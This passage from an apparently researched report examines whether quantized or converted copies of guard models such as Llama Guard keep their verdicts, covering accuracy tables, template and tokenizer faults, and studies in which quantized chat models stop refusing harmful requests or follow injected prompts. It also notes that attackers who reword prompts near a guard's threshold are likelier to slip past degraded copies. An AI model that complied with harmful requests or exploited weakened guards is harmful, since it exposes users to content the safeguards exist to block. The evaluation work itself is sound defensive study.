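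Meta also rounded the weights to four bits and the inputs to each layer to eight. It used quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding while the model learns. Unlike a one-step conversion, this allows training to adjust the weights to values that work well after rounding.

The last cut was to the guard's output layer. A Llama model scores about 128,000 tokens at every step, but the guard uses only 20 of them, such as "safe", "unsafe" and "S". Meta deleted the output weights for the rest, which shrank the layer from 262.6 million weights to 40,960. This shouldn't change any of the guard's verdicts, because its verdicts don't use the deleted tokens.

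Without the old output layer, about 860 million weights remain. At half a byte each, they take up 430 MB of the final size, and the scales and a few unrounded parts account for the rest. Cutting the output layer alone saved 131 MB.

The card compares the compressed guard with the ordinary 1B guard on Meta's internal test in ten languages and on XSTest.

| Test | F1, 1B | F1, INT4 | False positive rate, 1B | False positive rate, INT4 |
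|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.845 | 0.835 | 3.6% | 14.5% |
| Italian | 0.897 | 0.897 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Spanish | 0.837 | 0.852 | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.763 | 0.830 | 11.4% | 10.9% |
| Hindi | 0.680 | 0.564 | 5.7% | 11.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.723 | 0.792 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 | 0.833 | 8.3% | 12.1% |
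| Thai | 0.749 | 0.831 | 7.8% | 11.4% |
| XSTest | 0.821 | 0.737 | 6.8% | 15.2% |

Average F1 across the ten languages was 0.821 for both guards, but the average false positive rate, the share of safe messages flagged, rose from 7.9% to 11.5%. F1 fell in French, German, Hindi and Indonesian. A small change in F1 can hide a large rise in false positives. In German, F1 fell by only 0.010 while the false positive rate rose fourfold. The false positive rate also rose in Hindi. The two guards' Italian figures are identical to three decimal places, which would be an odd coincidence for such different models and may be a copying error.

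Fedorov and colleagues describe the compressed guard's scores as comparable to or better than those of the 1B guard. In their paper, the compressed guard does better on both measures in English and five of eight other languages, but on the older model card it does so only in English and Portuguese. The two documents evidently use different figures. Both support the claim that a guard can lose six-sevenths of its size and still work, but a deployer with German or Hindi users would want to know which figures apply to the released file.

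### Other compressed guards

Other developers also compress guards, and some of the models that uploaders treat as originals are already compressed. Meta made Llama Guard 4 by removing parts of a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and then training the remainder on safety data, according to the card reprinted as *Llama Guard 4 12B*. IBM cut its Granite Guardian guard from 8 billion weights to 5 billion by removing redundant layers. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the smaller guard runs 1.4 times faster with no loss of accuracy and ranked third on GuardBench. IBM also publishes its own 4-bit to 16-bit GGUF files of this guard as *granite-guardian-3.2-5b-GGUF*.

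Developers don't always publish test results for their own compressed files. In 2026 Ant Group released a family of guards called SingGuard, with official GGUF versions at 4, 8 and 16 bits. On the cards for inclusionAI's *SingGuard-8b-GGUF* and the smaller *SingGuard-2b-GGUF*, the developer claims the best average performance across six groups of safety benchmarks but gives no scores for the quantized files. The example commands on both pages fetch a 4-bit version. The releases suggest that the developer considers 4-bit files good enough to publish, which is some evidence of their quality, but a deployer can't tell how much accuracy they lose.

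NVIDIA gives scores for its guard in *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025): 85.3 on its own test set, 76.1 on PolyGuardPrompts, 91.5 on RTP-LX, 95.4 on MultiJail and 67.0 on XSafety. None of these scores is for a compressed version. The highest and lowest differ by 28 points, much more than any average loss in Red Hat's tests, so the choice of test set can affect a guard's score more than the choice between the original and a compressed file.

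İSKİ, Istanbul's water and sewerage authority, tested its 4-bit copy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B against the original. The guard labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial while the main model is still writing. The conversion, published as *Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B-bnb-fp4*, reduced the weights from 8.05 GB to 2.67 GB. On the same 200 samples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, the copy had an F1 of 84.3% and the original 83.3%, a difference İSKİ rightly treats as noise.

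İSKİ also tried nf4, the more common 4-bit format in the same software. On 24 test scenarios in English and Turkish, its chosen fp4 copy matched the original's label in 96% of cases and the nf4 copy in 92%. All three nf4 configurations changed the label of the same Turkish jailbreak from unsafe to controversial. İSKİ acknowledges that one message is little evidence about the two formats in general, but the repeated miss shows that files of the same size and bit count can produce different labels.

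Defenders of careful copies could also argue from İSKİ's tests that a deployer's choice of threshold can change a guard's behaviour far more than a good conversion does. İSKİ compared two decision rules for the same fp4 copy on 1,000 BeaverTails samples. Taking the most likely label gave a recall of 79.7% and a false positive rate of 10.3%. Flagging every message with a combined probability of at least 0.30 for "unsafe" and "controversial" raised recall to 86.3% and the false positive rate to 19.3%.

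### How far these results apply to an uploader's copy

Meta's INT4 guard shows that a guard can still work well after heavy compression when its developer has the training data, a larger guard to use as a teacher and a test set in ten languages. An uploader who runs a conversion command usually has none of these. The guard is also a poor example of a faithful copy, because Meta trained it to imitate the 8B guard, not the 1B guard it replaced. Its gains in Thai and Portuguese may well come from the better teacher, in which case they don't show that compression was harmless. Meta still tells developers in the model card to test the guard before deployment.

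Defenders reply that Meta had to retrain because it removed a quarter of the layers. An 8-bit conversion removes nothing and changes each weight only slightly, so retraining has much less to correct. Red Hat's FP8 copy supports this argument directly, since Red Hat made it without retraining or sample data and it matched the original on average. Meta's 8-bit guard lost a little recall but stayed close to the original.

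This is a good reply for eight bits, and it probably extends to the common Q8_0 files. Red Hat's 8-bit integer copy uses one scale for each output channel, which covers far more weights than Q8_0's blocks of 32, so Q8_0 should round more finely. But this is an inference from the formats, and llama.cpp runs the model with different code from vLLM. Using eight bits also doesn't guarantee that a model's behaviour is preserved. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that two 8-bit methods left the rate of safe answers from Google's Gemma 7B almost unchanged, while a third, SmoothQuant, made nearly all its answers invalid. A few test messages would expose a failure that severe, but not a small loss of recall.

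At four bits, the case depends more on who made the file and how. Red Hat's GPTQ copy held up well on average, as did İSKİ's copy, in a format İSKİ chose after comparing alternatives. Some uploaders take similar care. *Experimental layer-wise quantization of meta-llama/Llama-Guard-3-8B*, for example, keeps the most important layers at higher precision and compares the resulting files with plainer conversions. The case is much weaker for an unknown 4-bit file with no test results, and none of these guard tests covers the 3-bit files that some uploaders offer.

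The argument from rounding also covers only the weights. Mrowinski recommends the 8-bit copy *Llama-Guard-3-1B-GGUF-INT8* over Meta's INT4 guard, citing the INT4 guard's high false positive rate in German. The model card puts the copy at about 99% of the original's precision but doesn't describe a test. That figure is plausible for the rounding alone, but the prompt template on the same page omits the list of hazard categories. A deployer who pastes in the template would therefore give an almost perfect copy of the weights an input that Meta never tested.

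## The case that every converted guard must be tested again

People who want every copy re-verified argue that the F1 and recall figures that defenders of conversion cite are averages, which can stay the same while many individual verdicts change. Suppose a guard classifies 900 of 1,000 messages correctly. If conversion turns 30 correct verdicts into errors and 30 errors into correct verdicts, the copy still classifies 900 correctly but treats 60 messages differently. Some of the 30 new errors may be on attacks that the deployer had tested and believed the guard would block.

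Published tests of guards mostly don't show such changes. When the recall of Meta's 8-bit guard fell by 0.020 on multilingual responses, at least 20 verdicts flipped for every 1,000 unsafe responses. The 8-bit version could have missed 20 that the original caught and caught none that the original missed, or it could have missed 60 and caught 40.

### How a small shift flips a verdict

The margin is the distance between *m* (the "unsafe" score minus the "safe" score) and the threshold. A message with an *m* of 0.4 has a 0.60 probability of being unsafe, so a guard with a threshold of 0.5 flags it. If rounding lowers *m* by 0.6, to −0.2, the probability falls to 0.45 and the copy passes the message as safe. The same shift in a message with an *m* of 5 lowers the probability only from 0.993 to 0.988, so the copy still flags it.

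If conversion moves each of the two scores by at most *η*, it moves *m* by at most 2*η*, because at worst one score rises by *η* while the other falls by *η*. Only messages within 2*η* of the threshold can therefore change verdict.

*Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiselev, 2026) measured how strongly flips concentrate in borderline cases. It compared the decisions of small image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories, before and after their weights were rounded. It looked separately at the fifth of test images on which the original classifier's two highest scores were closest. The table's last column is calculated from the other two percentages.

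| Bits per weight | Decisions changed, all images | Decisions changed, borderline fifth | Share of all changes in the borderline fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.4% | 16.9% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 11.8% | 39.8% | 67% |
| 3 | 26.2% | 53.5% | 41% |

At six bits, nearly all the changed decisions were in the fifth of images on which the original model was least confident. Coarser rounding also changed decisions outside this fifth, and at three bits most of the changes were there. In a larger test on the full collection, 6-bit rounding reduced accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points but changed 5.3% of decisions.

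These percentages probably overstate what would happen to a good guard. Kiselev's classifiers had ten categories and were right only about 55% to 70% of the time, so their confidence must have been low on many images. Results for other image classifiers vary widely at eight bits. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested models trained to tolerate rounding, and only 240 of 964,920 predictions changed. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026), the accuracy of one common design fell from 73.0% to 66.5%, while two others lost one or two points.

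The same pattern appears in language models. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) summarises two earlier studies. Dutta and colleagues found that 5% to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong after quantization, while accuracy fell by less than 2%. Hua and colleagues tested 50 quantized models and found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased, although average bias scores hardly changed. Responses that the original model had been uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change.

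Defenders of conversion can reply that missing a message the original scored at 0.60 matters little, because that score was close to even odds. This is reasonable for ordinary traffic if flips in the two directions roughly cancel. The argument is weaker if the conversion shifts most scores the same way, as Meta's and Red Hat's results suggest some conversions do. It is also weaker against attackers who reword a request until the guard passes it, because their attempts are likely to end up near the threshold.

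Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *When Bits Break Recourse*, tested inputs of this kind on classifiers that make decisions about people from tables of personal data. For each person, they computed a small change to the record that reversed the original model's decision, then tested the altered record on a quantized copy. On one standard dataset, 12.1% of these changes no longer worked, even though the quantization method had preserved accuracy. Prompts that a guard only just flags would be similarly liable to go unflagged after quantization.

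### Thresholds tuned on the original

Many deployers choose a threshold from the original model's scores. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors including Prompt Guard 2, uses a typical procedure. It runs each detector on harmless prompts and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores, so that the detector flags about 1% of those prompts.

After a conversion, that threshold may no longer be at the 99th percentile. Suppose that *m* for harmless messages follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and that conversion raises every *m* by 0.6. The old threshold now flags 2.1% of harmless messages, about twice the intended 1%. Lowering every *m* by 0.6 would instead cut false alarms to 0.4%, but the guard would also miss more attacks. In both cases the messages keep their order, so a new threshold would fix the problem completely.

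*TamilEOT* (2026) describes a classifier for telephone speech that detects when a Tamil speaker has finished talking. One 8-bit method lowered the smaller version's accuracy by 4.0 points but its AUC only from 0.904 to 0.899. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold, and a new threshold may recover much of the lost accuracy. In the larger version, the same method lowered AUC from 0.922 to 0.792, and changing the threshold can't repair that. Another 8-bit method did not measurably harm either version. Deployers need labelled examples to tell which of these has happened to their copy.

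### Chat models that kept their quality and stopped refusing

Most research on safety after quantization covers chat models, which are supposed to refuse harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined the common shortcut of checking a converted model's general quality and assuming that its safety has been preserved too.

The study used six chat models from four families, the largest with about seven billion weights. It compared the six baselines with 34 GGUF files and 11 four-bit files made with GPTQ or the similar method AWQ. Each version received 735 prompts to test quality and 468 to test safety, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, and questions meant to draw out false or biased answers. Kadadekar classed a file as a "hidden danger" if quality stayed within two percentage points of the baseline, or improved, while refusals fell by at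 least ten points. Nine files met this definition and a tenth narrowly missed it. The quality measure in the table is BERTScore, which compares a model's answer with a reference answer.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
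| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Q2_K (near miss) | −2.1 | −11.4 |

A team that tested quality first would probably have approved all of these files. A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and all ten cases remained. One is still doubtful because it depends on how the tester counts refusals. By the first judge's labels, no Q3_K_S file changed its refusal rate by more than 8.2 points.

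The method of quantization mattered more than the number of bits. After all its checks, the study rejected nine of the eleven GPTQ and AWQ files but only one of six Q4_K_M files, though all use four to five bits per weight. It rejected none of the 16 files at Q5_K_M, Q6_K or Q8_0, whose refusal rates moved by at most 2.7 points according to the first judge. This is evidence that conversion to GGUF at five or more bits is fairly safe. Kadadekar still treats Q5_K_M only as a level below which extra caution is needed, and recommends testing safety directly at every level.

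Kadadekar also looked inside the models for a sign that would warn of lost refusals, and found none that worked. The direction in a model's internal states associated with refusing stayed almost the same as in the original in every GPTQ and AWQ version (a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means identical), even in versions that had lost most of their refusals. This weakens the case based on Messenger's measurements, which were also of internal states.

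*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar split between quality and safety in medicine. Of five models tested at four bits, Qwen2.5 7B kept its accuracy best on one set of medical exam questions but had the largest fall in refusals of harmful medical requests, 17.8%. The 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ versions of that model are not among Kadadekar's ten cases, so a file that passes one safety test may fail another. The clinical study broadly recommends 8-bit GPTQ, but calls for 4-bit versions to be tested on every task they will perform. In four of the five models, attempts to repair the 4-bit version by retraining or changing the sample texts improved results on one exam set but worsened them on another.

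### Bias that appears after quantization

In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tracked individual answers instead of averages. They gave three chat models 12,148 questions about people of different ages, genders, races, religions and incomes. The context never contained enough information to answer, so the right choice was always "unknown". Each model answered every question five times at each of five precisions.

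The table covers the questions on which the 16-bit model never chose the stereotyped answer. For each model, it shows the share of those questions on which the model gave at least one stereotyped answer after quantization, followed by the change in perplexity.

| Bits | Phi-3.5-mini | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5% (perplexity −0.2%) | 0.9% (+0.1%) | 0.1% (+0.1%) |
| 6 | 1.3% (+1.5%) | 0.9% (+0.4%) | 0.3% (+0.4%) |
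| 4 | 3.4% (+10.5%) | 5.6% (+2.8%) | 2.2% (+4.0%) |
| 3 | 21.1% (+83.3%) | 17.7% (+10.2%) | 6.0% (+27.5%) |

Mistral is the clearest example of a hidden change. At four bits its perplexity rose by only 2.8%, but it gave stereotyped answers to 5.6% of the questions it had previously answered without bias. Few people would overlook a rise like Phi's, which was 83% at three bits. The abstract reports that perplexity rose by less than 3% at four bits for all three models, which doesn't match the study's figures for Phi and Qwen.

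The 8-bit figures may be mostly noise. The models chose their answers with some randomness, and questions that drew no stereotyped answers at the start could only get worse. A second run of the unchanged 16-bit model would probably also have produced a few stereotyped answers to these questions, but the comparison sets its rate at zero by definition. Noise is a much less likely explanation for the jump between four and three bits. Compression also disrupted learned behaviour in both directions, since the three-bit model chose the stereotype only about 71% of the time on questions where the original always chose it.

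This may be the chat-model study most relevant to guards, because each answer was a single letter chosen from three options. That is much closer to a choice between "safe" and "unsafe" than a written refusal is.

### Tests of copies taken from Hugging Face

The researchers in these studies mostly tested conversions they had made themselves. Chen and colleagues instead tested popular models as other people had published them, in 105 pairs, each with a parent model and a model derived from it. They measured how often each model made claims that its source text didn't support (hallucination, 10,000 passages), how often it complied with harmful requests (jailbreak, 520 cases), and how often it followed instructions hidden in its input (prompt injection, 4,900 cases).

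Only 12 of the 105 pairs involved quantization. They came from four parents, each with a 2-bit, a 4-bit and an 8-bit copy. The 4-bit and 8-bit copies mostly kept their parents' risk levels. The 2-bit copies generally hallucinated more, especially those of the two smallest parents, which had 0.5 and 1.8 billion weights.

Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that low-bit quantization tends to increase jailbreak rates, but in their detailed results the rates for jailbreaks and prompt injections often dropped suddenly at two bits. A likely reason is that a badly damaged model can't follow harmful instructions any better than harmless ones. Such damage would improve a chat model's jailbreak score, but the same damage could keep a guard from writing "unsafe" when it should. Chen and colleagues left out copies without a prompt template, so their sample favours better-documented uploads.

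Fine-tuning changed the models more than moderate quantization did. In 19 pairs where the uploader had retrained all the weights, the success rate of prompt injections rose by 0.16 to 0.36, with a median of 0.22. In 16 pairs where the uploader had trained only a small adapter, the median change was zero. In 40 pairs with other or unclear kinds of fine-tuning, the median rise was 0.11. The last 18 pairs involved eight merged models, whose risks usually resembled those of their best or worst parent. A fully retrained or merged guard therefore probably needs a new test more urgently than one that has only been rounded to eight bits.

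### Where moderate quantization did no harm

Several studies found that quantization did little damage to safety at either eight or four bits. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), human raters scored the safety of answers from quantized Llama models. One 4-bit method, QUIK, scored within 0.5% of the 16-bit model, while a 2-bit method did worse. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, AWQ and GPTQ slightly raised the share of safe answers from Gemma 7B, although both did badly in Kadadekar's tests. With Llama 3.1 8B, AWQ lowered that share from 83.3% to 80.6%, but the difference was smaller than the standard deviation of the results.

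In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) distinguished recognising danger from refusing. Their method reads out which words a model is internally ready to produce just before it answers. They counted words related to danger or refusal for 313 harmful prompts and 320 harmless ones that merely sounded alarming. They then calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that a random harmful prompt evokes more such words than a random harmless one. At eight bits, the AUC changed by no more than 0.011 in any of six models. At four bits, it fell from 0.895 to 0.854 in the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, and barely changed in the four larger models with normal safety training. None of the six gave a higher share of harmful answers at four bits than the original did.

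Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, suggest that the structure of the compression error matters as well as its size. They asked models to list the steps of a written procedure and counted the steps that didn't belong. Replacing weight matrices with simpler approximations raised Mistral 7B's perplexity by only 7% but added 1.7 wrong steps per answer. Removing small weights raised perplexity more but added no wrong steps. Moderate quantization also passed the test, but stronger quantization failed. Uploaders of guards mostly quantize, so these results are mildly reassuring, but low perplexity isn't enough to show that a copy is safe.

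### A direct test of a quantized guard

Independent tests of quantized guards are very rare. Meta, Red Hat and İSKİ all tested their own conversions. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (Shahin and Alsmadi, 2026) is an exception. Shahin and Alsmadi tested five Llama chat or base models and five versions of Llama Guard on 100 adversarial prompts, ten for each of ten security risks such as prompt injection and data poisoning. Llama Guard 3 8B detected 33 of the prompts and its 8-bit version detected 28. The 8-bit version was also slower, taking 0.42 seconds per prompt against 0.17. Shahin and Alsmadi conclude that quantization appears to be a poor strategy for security.

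The data don't support such a broad conclusion. Even if the 8-bit version had missed five attacks that the original caught, and caught none that the original missed, a difference that lopsided would arise by chance about 6% of the time. If each version had caught some attacks that the other missed, the evidence would be even weaker. The test also included no harmless prompts, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

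The test set-up raises further doubts. Shahin and Alsmadi asked every model "is this prompt safe or not?" instead of using the wording Llama Guard was trained on. Several of their risks, such as leaking a system prompt, don't directly match the guard's hazard categories, which may explain why even the original missed two-thirds of the prompts. The reported memory use is also implausible, at 4.89 GB for the 16 GB original and 2.45 GB for the 8-bit version. Either the measurements are wrong or the models weren't running at the stated precision.

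İSKİ's comparison of 24 scenarios is more useful for counting changed labels, because it matched labels one by one. However, the copy it chose changed only one label, which is compatible with a true rate of change from well under 1% to about 20%.

### What carries over from chat models to guards

The argument about margins carries over fully because it is arithmetic and applies to any model that compares scores. So does the point that a stable average puts no useful limit on the number of flips, for the same reason.

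The size of the losses in chat models doesn't predict the size of the losses in guards. Later training teaches a chat model built to be helpful to refuse some requests, and this competes with its tendency to answer. A guard is trained to give verdicts and has no request to fulfil. Red Hat's results suggest that this difference matters. Its 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama Guard 4 lost 0.008 of average recall, while refusal rates in four of Kadadekar's six GPTQ chat models fell by 12 to 68 points without a matching loss of quality. The guard is also larger than any of those models, which may explain part of the difference.

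Researchers disagree about how separate a model's ability to recognise danger is from its tendency to refuse. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* includes a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose tendency to refuse had been removed. It averaged 73.9 on a test of safety knowledge, the same as the normal model. Prosvirnin and colleagues found the opposite in a similarly altered Qwen3 4B, whose internal recognition of danger fell nearly to chance. If the two are separate, a loss of refusals in a compressed chat model is weak evidence that a guard compressed in the same way will miss harmful messages.

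Small size is a more consistent warning sign. In Kadadekar's study, a model with about one billion weights lost the most, and the smallest models also changed most in the tests by Chen and by Prosvirnin. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) applied a version of Prosvirnin's method to even smaller models at four bits. Danger recognition fell from 0.564 to 0.430 in a model with 0.5 billion weights and rose from 0.581 to 0.665 in one with 135 million. Both models started close to chance, so these figures are only suggestive. Llama Guard 3 1B and the two Prompt Guard 2 models are in the same size range, so their 4-bit copies are good candidates to test first.

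## Faults in the template, tokenizer and output layer

The arguments about rounding error assume that a copy receives the right input and that the deployer's software reads its output correctly. If either assumption is wrong, a guard with accurate weights can give every message the same verdict.

### Copies whose verdicts depended on the tokenizer

Baharababah's *Llama Guard 1B Model Predictions After Quantization* compared Meta's Llama Guard 3 1B with two GGUF copies, from TensorBlock and legraphista. Meta's original classified some messages as safe and others as unsafe. The copies classified every message as unsafe when run with the original's tokenizer, and as safe when run with the copies' own tokenizers.

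Rounding alone can't explain this contrast, because the weights were the same with both tokenizers. The effect also looks too large for rounding to explain. Meta's 8B guard gave a harmless question about Linux an *m* (the "unsafe" score minus the "safe" score) of about −10, so *m* would have to rise by more than 10 for a copy to flag the question.

Rounding the weights may still have contributed. legraphista's *Llama Guard 3 1B IMat GGUF* offers files from eight bits per weight down to a nominal one bit, and Baharababah doesn't say which file the test used. A file badly damaged by rounding might give nearly the same score to every message, so a small change in the input could change the verdict on all of them at once.

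Baharababah asked whether GGUF's handling of tokenization was to blame, but nobody had replied when a mirror site saved the discussion, so the cause is unknown. Baharababah may have changed two things at once. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the tokenizer object also applies the chat template, so switching tokenizers can switch templates too. To separate the two, a tester could print the text each template produces, then the token IDs each tokenizer produces from the same text.

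Tokenizers can change a model's input. A model's vocabulary includes special markers, such as the one that opens the user's turn, and a tokenizer that splits a marker into ordinary characters hides the structure of the conversation from the model. The marker for the start of the text can also appear twice. *ggufdoctor* (2026), a free tool from the account saad-supernal for checking templates in GGUF files, tests for both problems. According to its documentation, llama.cpp removes the duplicate marker, but someone who fills in the template and then tokenizes the result separately in Transformers can end up with two. A tester who works this way may give the guard a different input from the one it gets in the product.

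### Copies that may lack a classification layer

Guards that output scores can also fail at the last layer. *Prompt-Guard*, uploaded by mondk, contains 6-bit and 8-bit GGUF files of a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections. Despite the name, the files are copies of RyanStudio's Mezzo-Prompt-Guard-v2-Large, not Meta's Prompt Guard. Mezzo's final layer turns the 1,024 numbers from the model's body into two scores, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe".

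The card warns that the output depends on how the GGUF file was made, and lists three possibilities.

| What the conversion kept | Size of the final layer | What the server returns | What the deployer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both class scores | 1,024 × 2 | Two raw scores, "safe" first | Convert them to probabilities |
| One combined score | 1,024 × 1 | One number with no fixed range | Find a threshold using prompts known to be safe or unsafe |
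| No classification layer | Missing | The numbers from the model's body | Add the original layer, or convert the model again |

In the card's example of the first outcome, the scores are −2.1 for "safe" and 3.4 for "unsafe". The difference is 5.5, which gives a probability of 0.996 that the input is unsafe. The second outcome occurs when the converter treats the guard as a reranker, a model that rates how relevant a document is to a search. A probability threshold of 0.5 then has no fixed meaning, and the deployer has to check whether a higher score means a more dangerous input or a less dangerous one.

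The third outcome leaves a file that still loads and returns numbers but can't classify anything. Software that treated the first two numbers as class scores would calculate a normal-looking probability from values unrelated to safety. The file size wouldn't reveal the problem, because the final layer has only 2,048 weights, while the 604 MB file holds about 570 million at 8.5 bits each.

mondk warns that this can happen but doesn't report seeing it. The card doesn't specify which outcome applies to the two files on the page, but it includes a short script for checking this by listing the layers in a file.

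Hugging Face's automatic instructions on the same page add to the risk because they start the file as if it were a chat model, without the two settings that mondk's command uses for classification. They also suggest llama.cpp's command-line chat program, which mondk describes as "not a reliable way to get a safe/unsafe verdict". For exact results, mondk recommends the original model.

### A chat model that answered only "safe" or "unsafe"

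*Run the model, it return* describes an ordinary chat model that TomTang downloaded from Hugging Face through Ollama, a program for running models locally. The model replied "safe" when TomTang typed "Hi", and it answered only "safe" or "unsafe" whatever the input.

TomTang then checked the model's settings in Ollama and found Llama Guard's instruction, including its 14 hazard categories, in place of a chat template. The chat model had followed that instruction. The same thing happened with a second model from the same uploader, mradermacher.

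The uploader, mradermacher, ran the first model in llama.cpp, got normal answers, and posted the template stored in the file, which was an ordinary chat template. When TomTang gave Ollama a chat template, the model worked there too. So the guard's template caused the one-word answers, and it didn't come from the file's template field. TomTang thought it had come with the model, while mradermacher suspected a configuration file on TomTang's computer. Neither of them tested these explanations.

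The template that TomTang posted also contains an error. Its first instruction switches between "User" and "Agent" messages depending on who wrote last, but its final instruction is always to assess the last User message. In Meta's template, both instructions switch. A real guard checking a chatbot's reply with TomTang's version would get contradictory instructions.

Giving a guard model an ordinary chat template is more dangerous than giving a chat model a guard's template, which makes the chat model useless but is obvious from the first reply. With an ordinary chat template, Llama Guard's input contains the user's message but no hazard categories and no request for a verdict. The guard may still write "safe" or "unsafe" because of its training, or it may write something else. Software that looks only for the word "unsafe", as any-guardrail does, would let a message through whenever the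 guard doesn't write that word.

A similar problem occurred with one of Meta's original models, where no conversion was involved. In *Seems not working correctly?*, jamie-de reported that a Llama Guard 3 model returned "safe" for requests such as how to make bombs, and that the hazard category made no sense when the model did return "unsafe". When someone from Meta asked for examples, jamie-de replied that the template had not been applied correctly.

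Some software can cause this mistake even when the user does nothing wrong. In llama.cpp, the file *llama-chat.cpp* contains a simple function that searches a template for familiar markers and then applies a built-in format. According to a comment in the code, the function doesn't interpret the template. If it finds the two markers that surround a role name in Llama 3, it uses the ordinary Llama 3 chat format. Llama Guard 3's template contains both markers, so a program that relied on this function would keep the markers and the message but drop the policy.

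llama.cpp also has a full template interpreter, which its server has used by default since December 2025. That change caused trouble of its own. ieaves (2026), in *Restores previous llama.cpp jinja behavior*, describes a small vision model whose template expected each message to be a list of parts. The server supplied plain text and reported an error. The fix, made in another program that uses llama.cpp, restored the earlier default. It presumably got the vision model running again, but it may also send guards back to the simple function. For a guard, the error message would have been the better outcome, since a deployer can't overlook it.

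### How a template gets lost between Hugging Face and Ollama

In May 2026 a user on Hugging Face's forum showed that a GGUF file can contain the right template while Ollama receives a different one. The user's thread, *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, examines a quantized copy of Google's chat model Gemma 4 uploaded by bartowski. The file held the full template, but Hugging Face sends Ollama the template separately from the weights. The template it sent was only 159 bytes long and had places for a system message, one prompt and one response.

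The user found the same problem in files from several large uploaders, but not in the version of Gemma 4 that Ollama hosts itself. Anyone could repeat this check by requesting the same files. Another forum member suggested that Hugging Face's conversion had probably fallen back on a generic template, which fits the evidence, but nobody in the discussion confirmed it.

The conversion is necessary because GGUF files store templates in Jinja, while Ollama uses the template language of the Go programming language. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* explains that Jinja is a programming language, with loops, conditions and variables, and that Gemma 4's template is about 250 lines long. Translating a template is therefore more like rewriting a small program than changing a file's format.

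According to its guide to using Ollama with GGUF models, Hugging Face automatically selects a template from a list of common ones, based on the template stored in the file. An uploader can override the choice by adding a separate file written in Go's template language. Hugging Face also publishes a converter, *@huggingface/ollama-utils*, which translates most templates automatically. It needs hand-written rules for templates it gets wrong and for those that change earlier messages, such as DeepSeek's, which removes the model's reasoning from previous turns.

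A bad match at this step would also explain what happened to TomTang. Both of TomTang's models came from Hugging Face through Ollama, and both had the same wrong template. But nobody in that discussion checked which template Hugging Face had sent, so this explanation is an inference.

According to *ggufdoctor*, when a user imports a GGUF file, Ollama 0.33.2 compares the file's template with 37 known ones. It counts the characters that would have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. If the count is below 100, Ollama uses one of 19 prepared Go templates instead of the file's own.

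This method would be risky for guards, because a short edit can change the policy. Deleting the 15 characters "S13: Elections." from Llama Guard's list removes a whole category. If the standard Llama Guard template were on the list of known templates, Ollama would treat the edited version as a match and could restore the category the deployer had removed. It could also remove a category that an uploader had added.

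If there is no match, current versions of Ollama run the file's Jinja template with llama.cpp's interpreter. This happened with nine of the ten real templates that *ggufdoctor* uses as test cases. On 5 June, about two weeks after the forum discussion, Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026) announced better compatibility with GGUF models through llama.cpp. That may not help with models from Hugging Face that come with a Go template. An earlier guide from Ollama describes a default template for imported models that passes on the user's text unchanged, so Llama Guard would receive the text without its policy or markers.

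The forum user's example was a chat model, and a short template is often good enough for simple chat. Replacing Llama Guard's template with a short one would do much more harm, because its template contains the policy.

### How often copies change the prompt

The best figures on altered templates come from *ggufdoctor*'s September 2026 survey. It took the 400 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, with at most two per publisher, and compared the text each copy's template produced with the text from the original's template. The comparison was possible for 185 repositories. The text differed in 26 of them (14.1%), or 26.8% when weighted by downloads.

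The survey covered models of all kinds, and some of the differences would matter little to a guard. In 20 of the 26 repositories, the text differed in conversations that used tools (external programs that a model can call). In 22 of the 26, it differed in at least one conversation without tools, and in the other four it differed only in conversations with tools.

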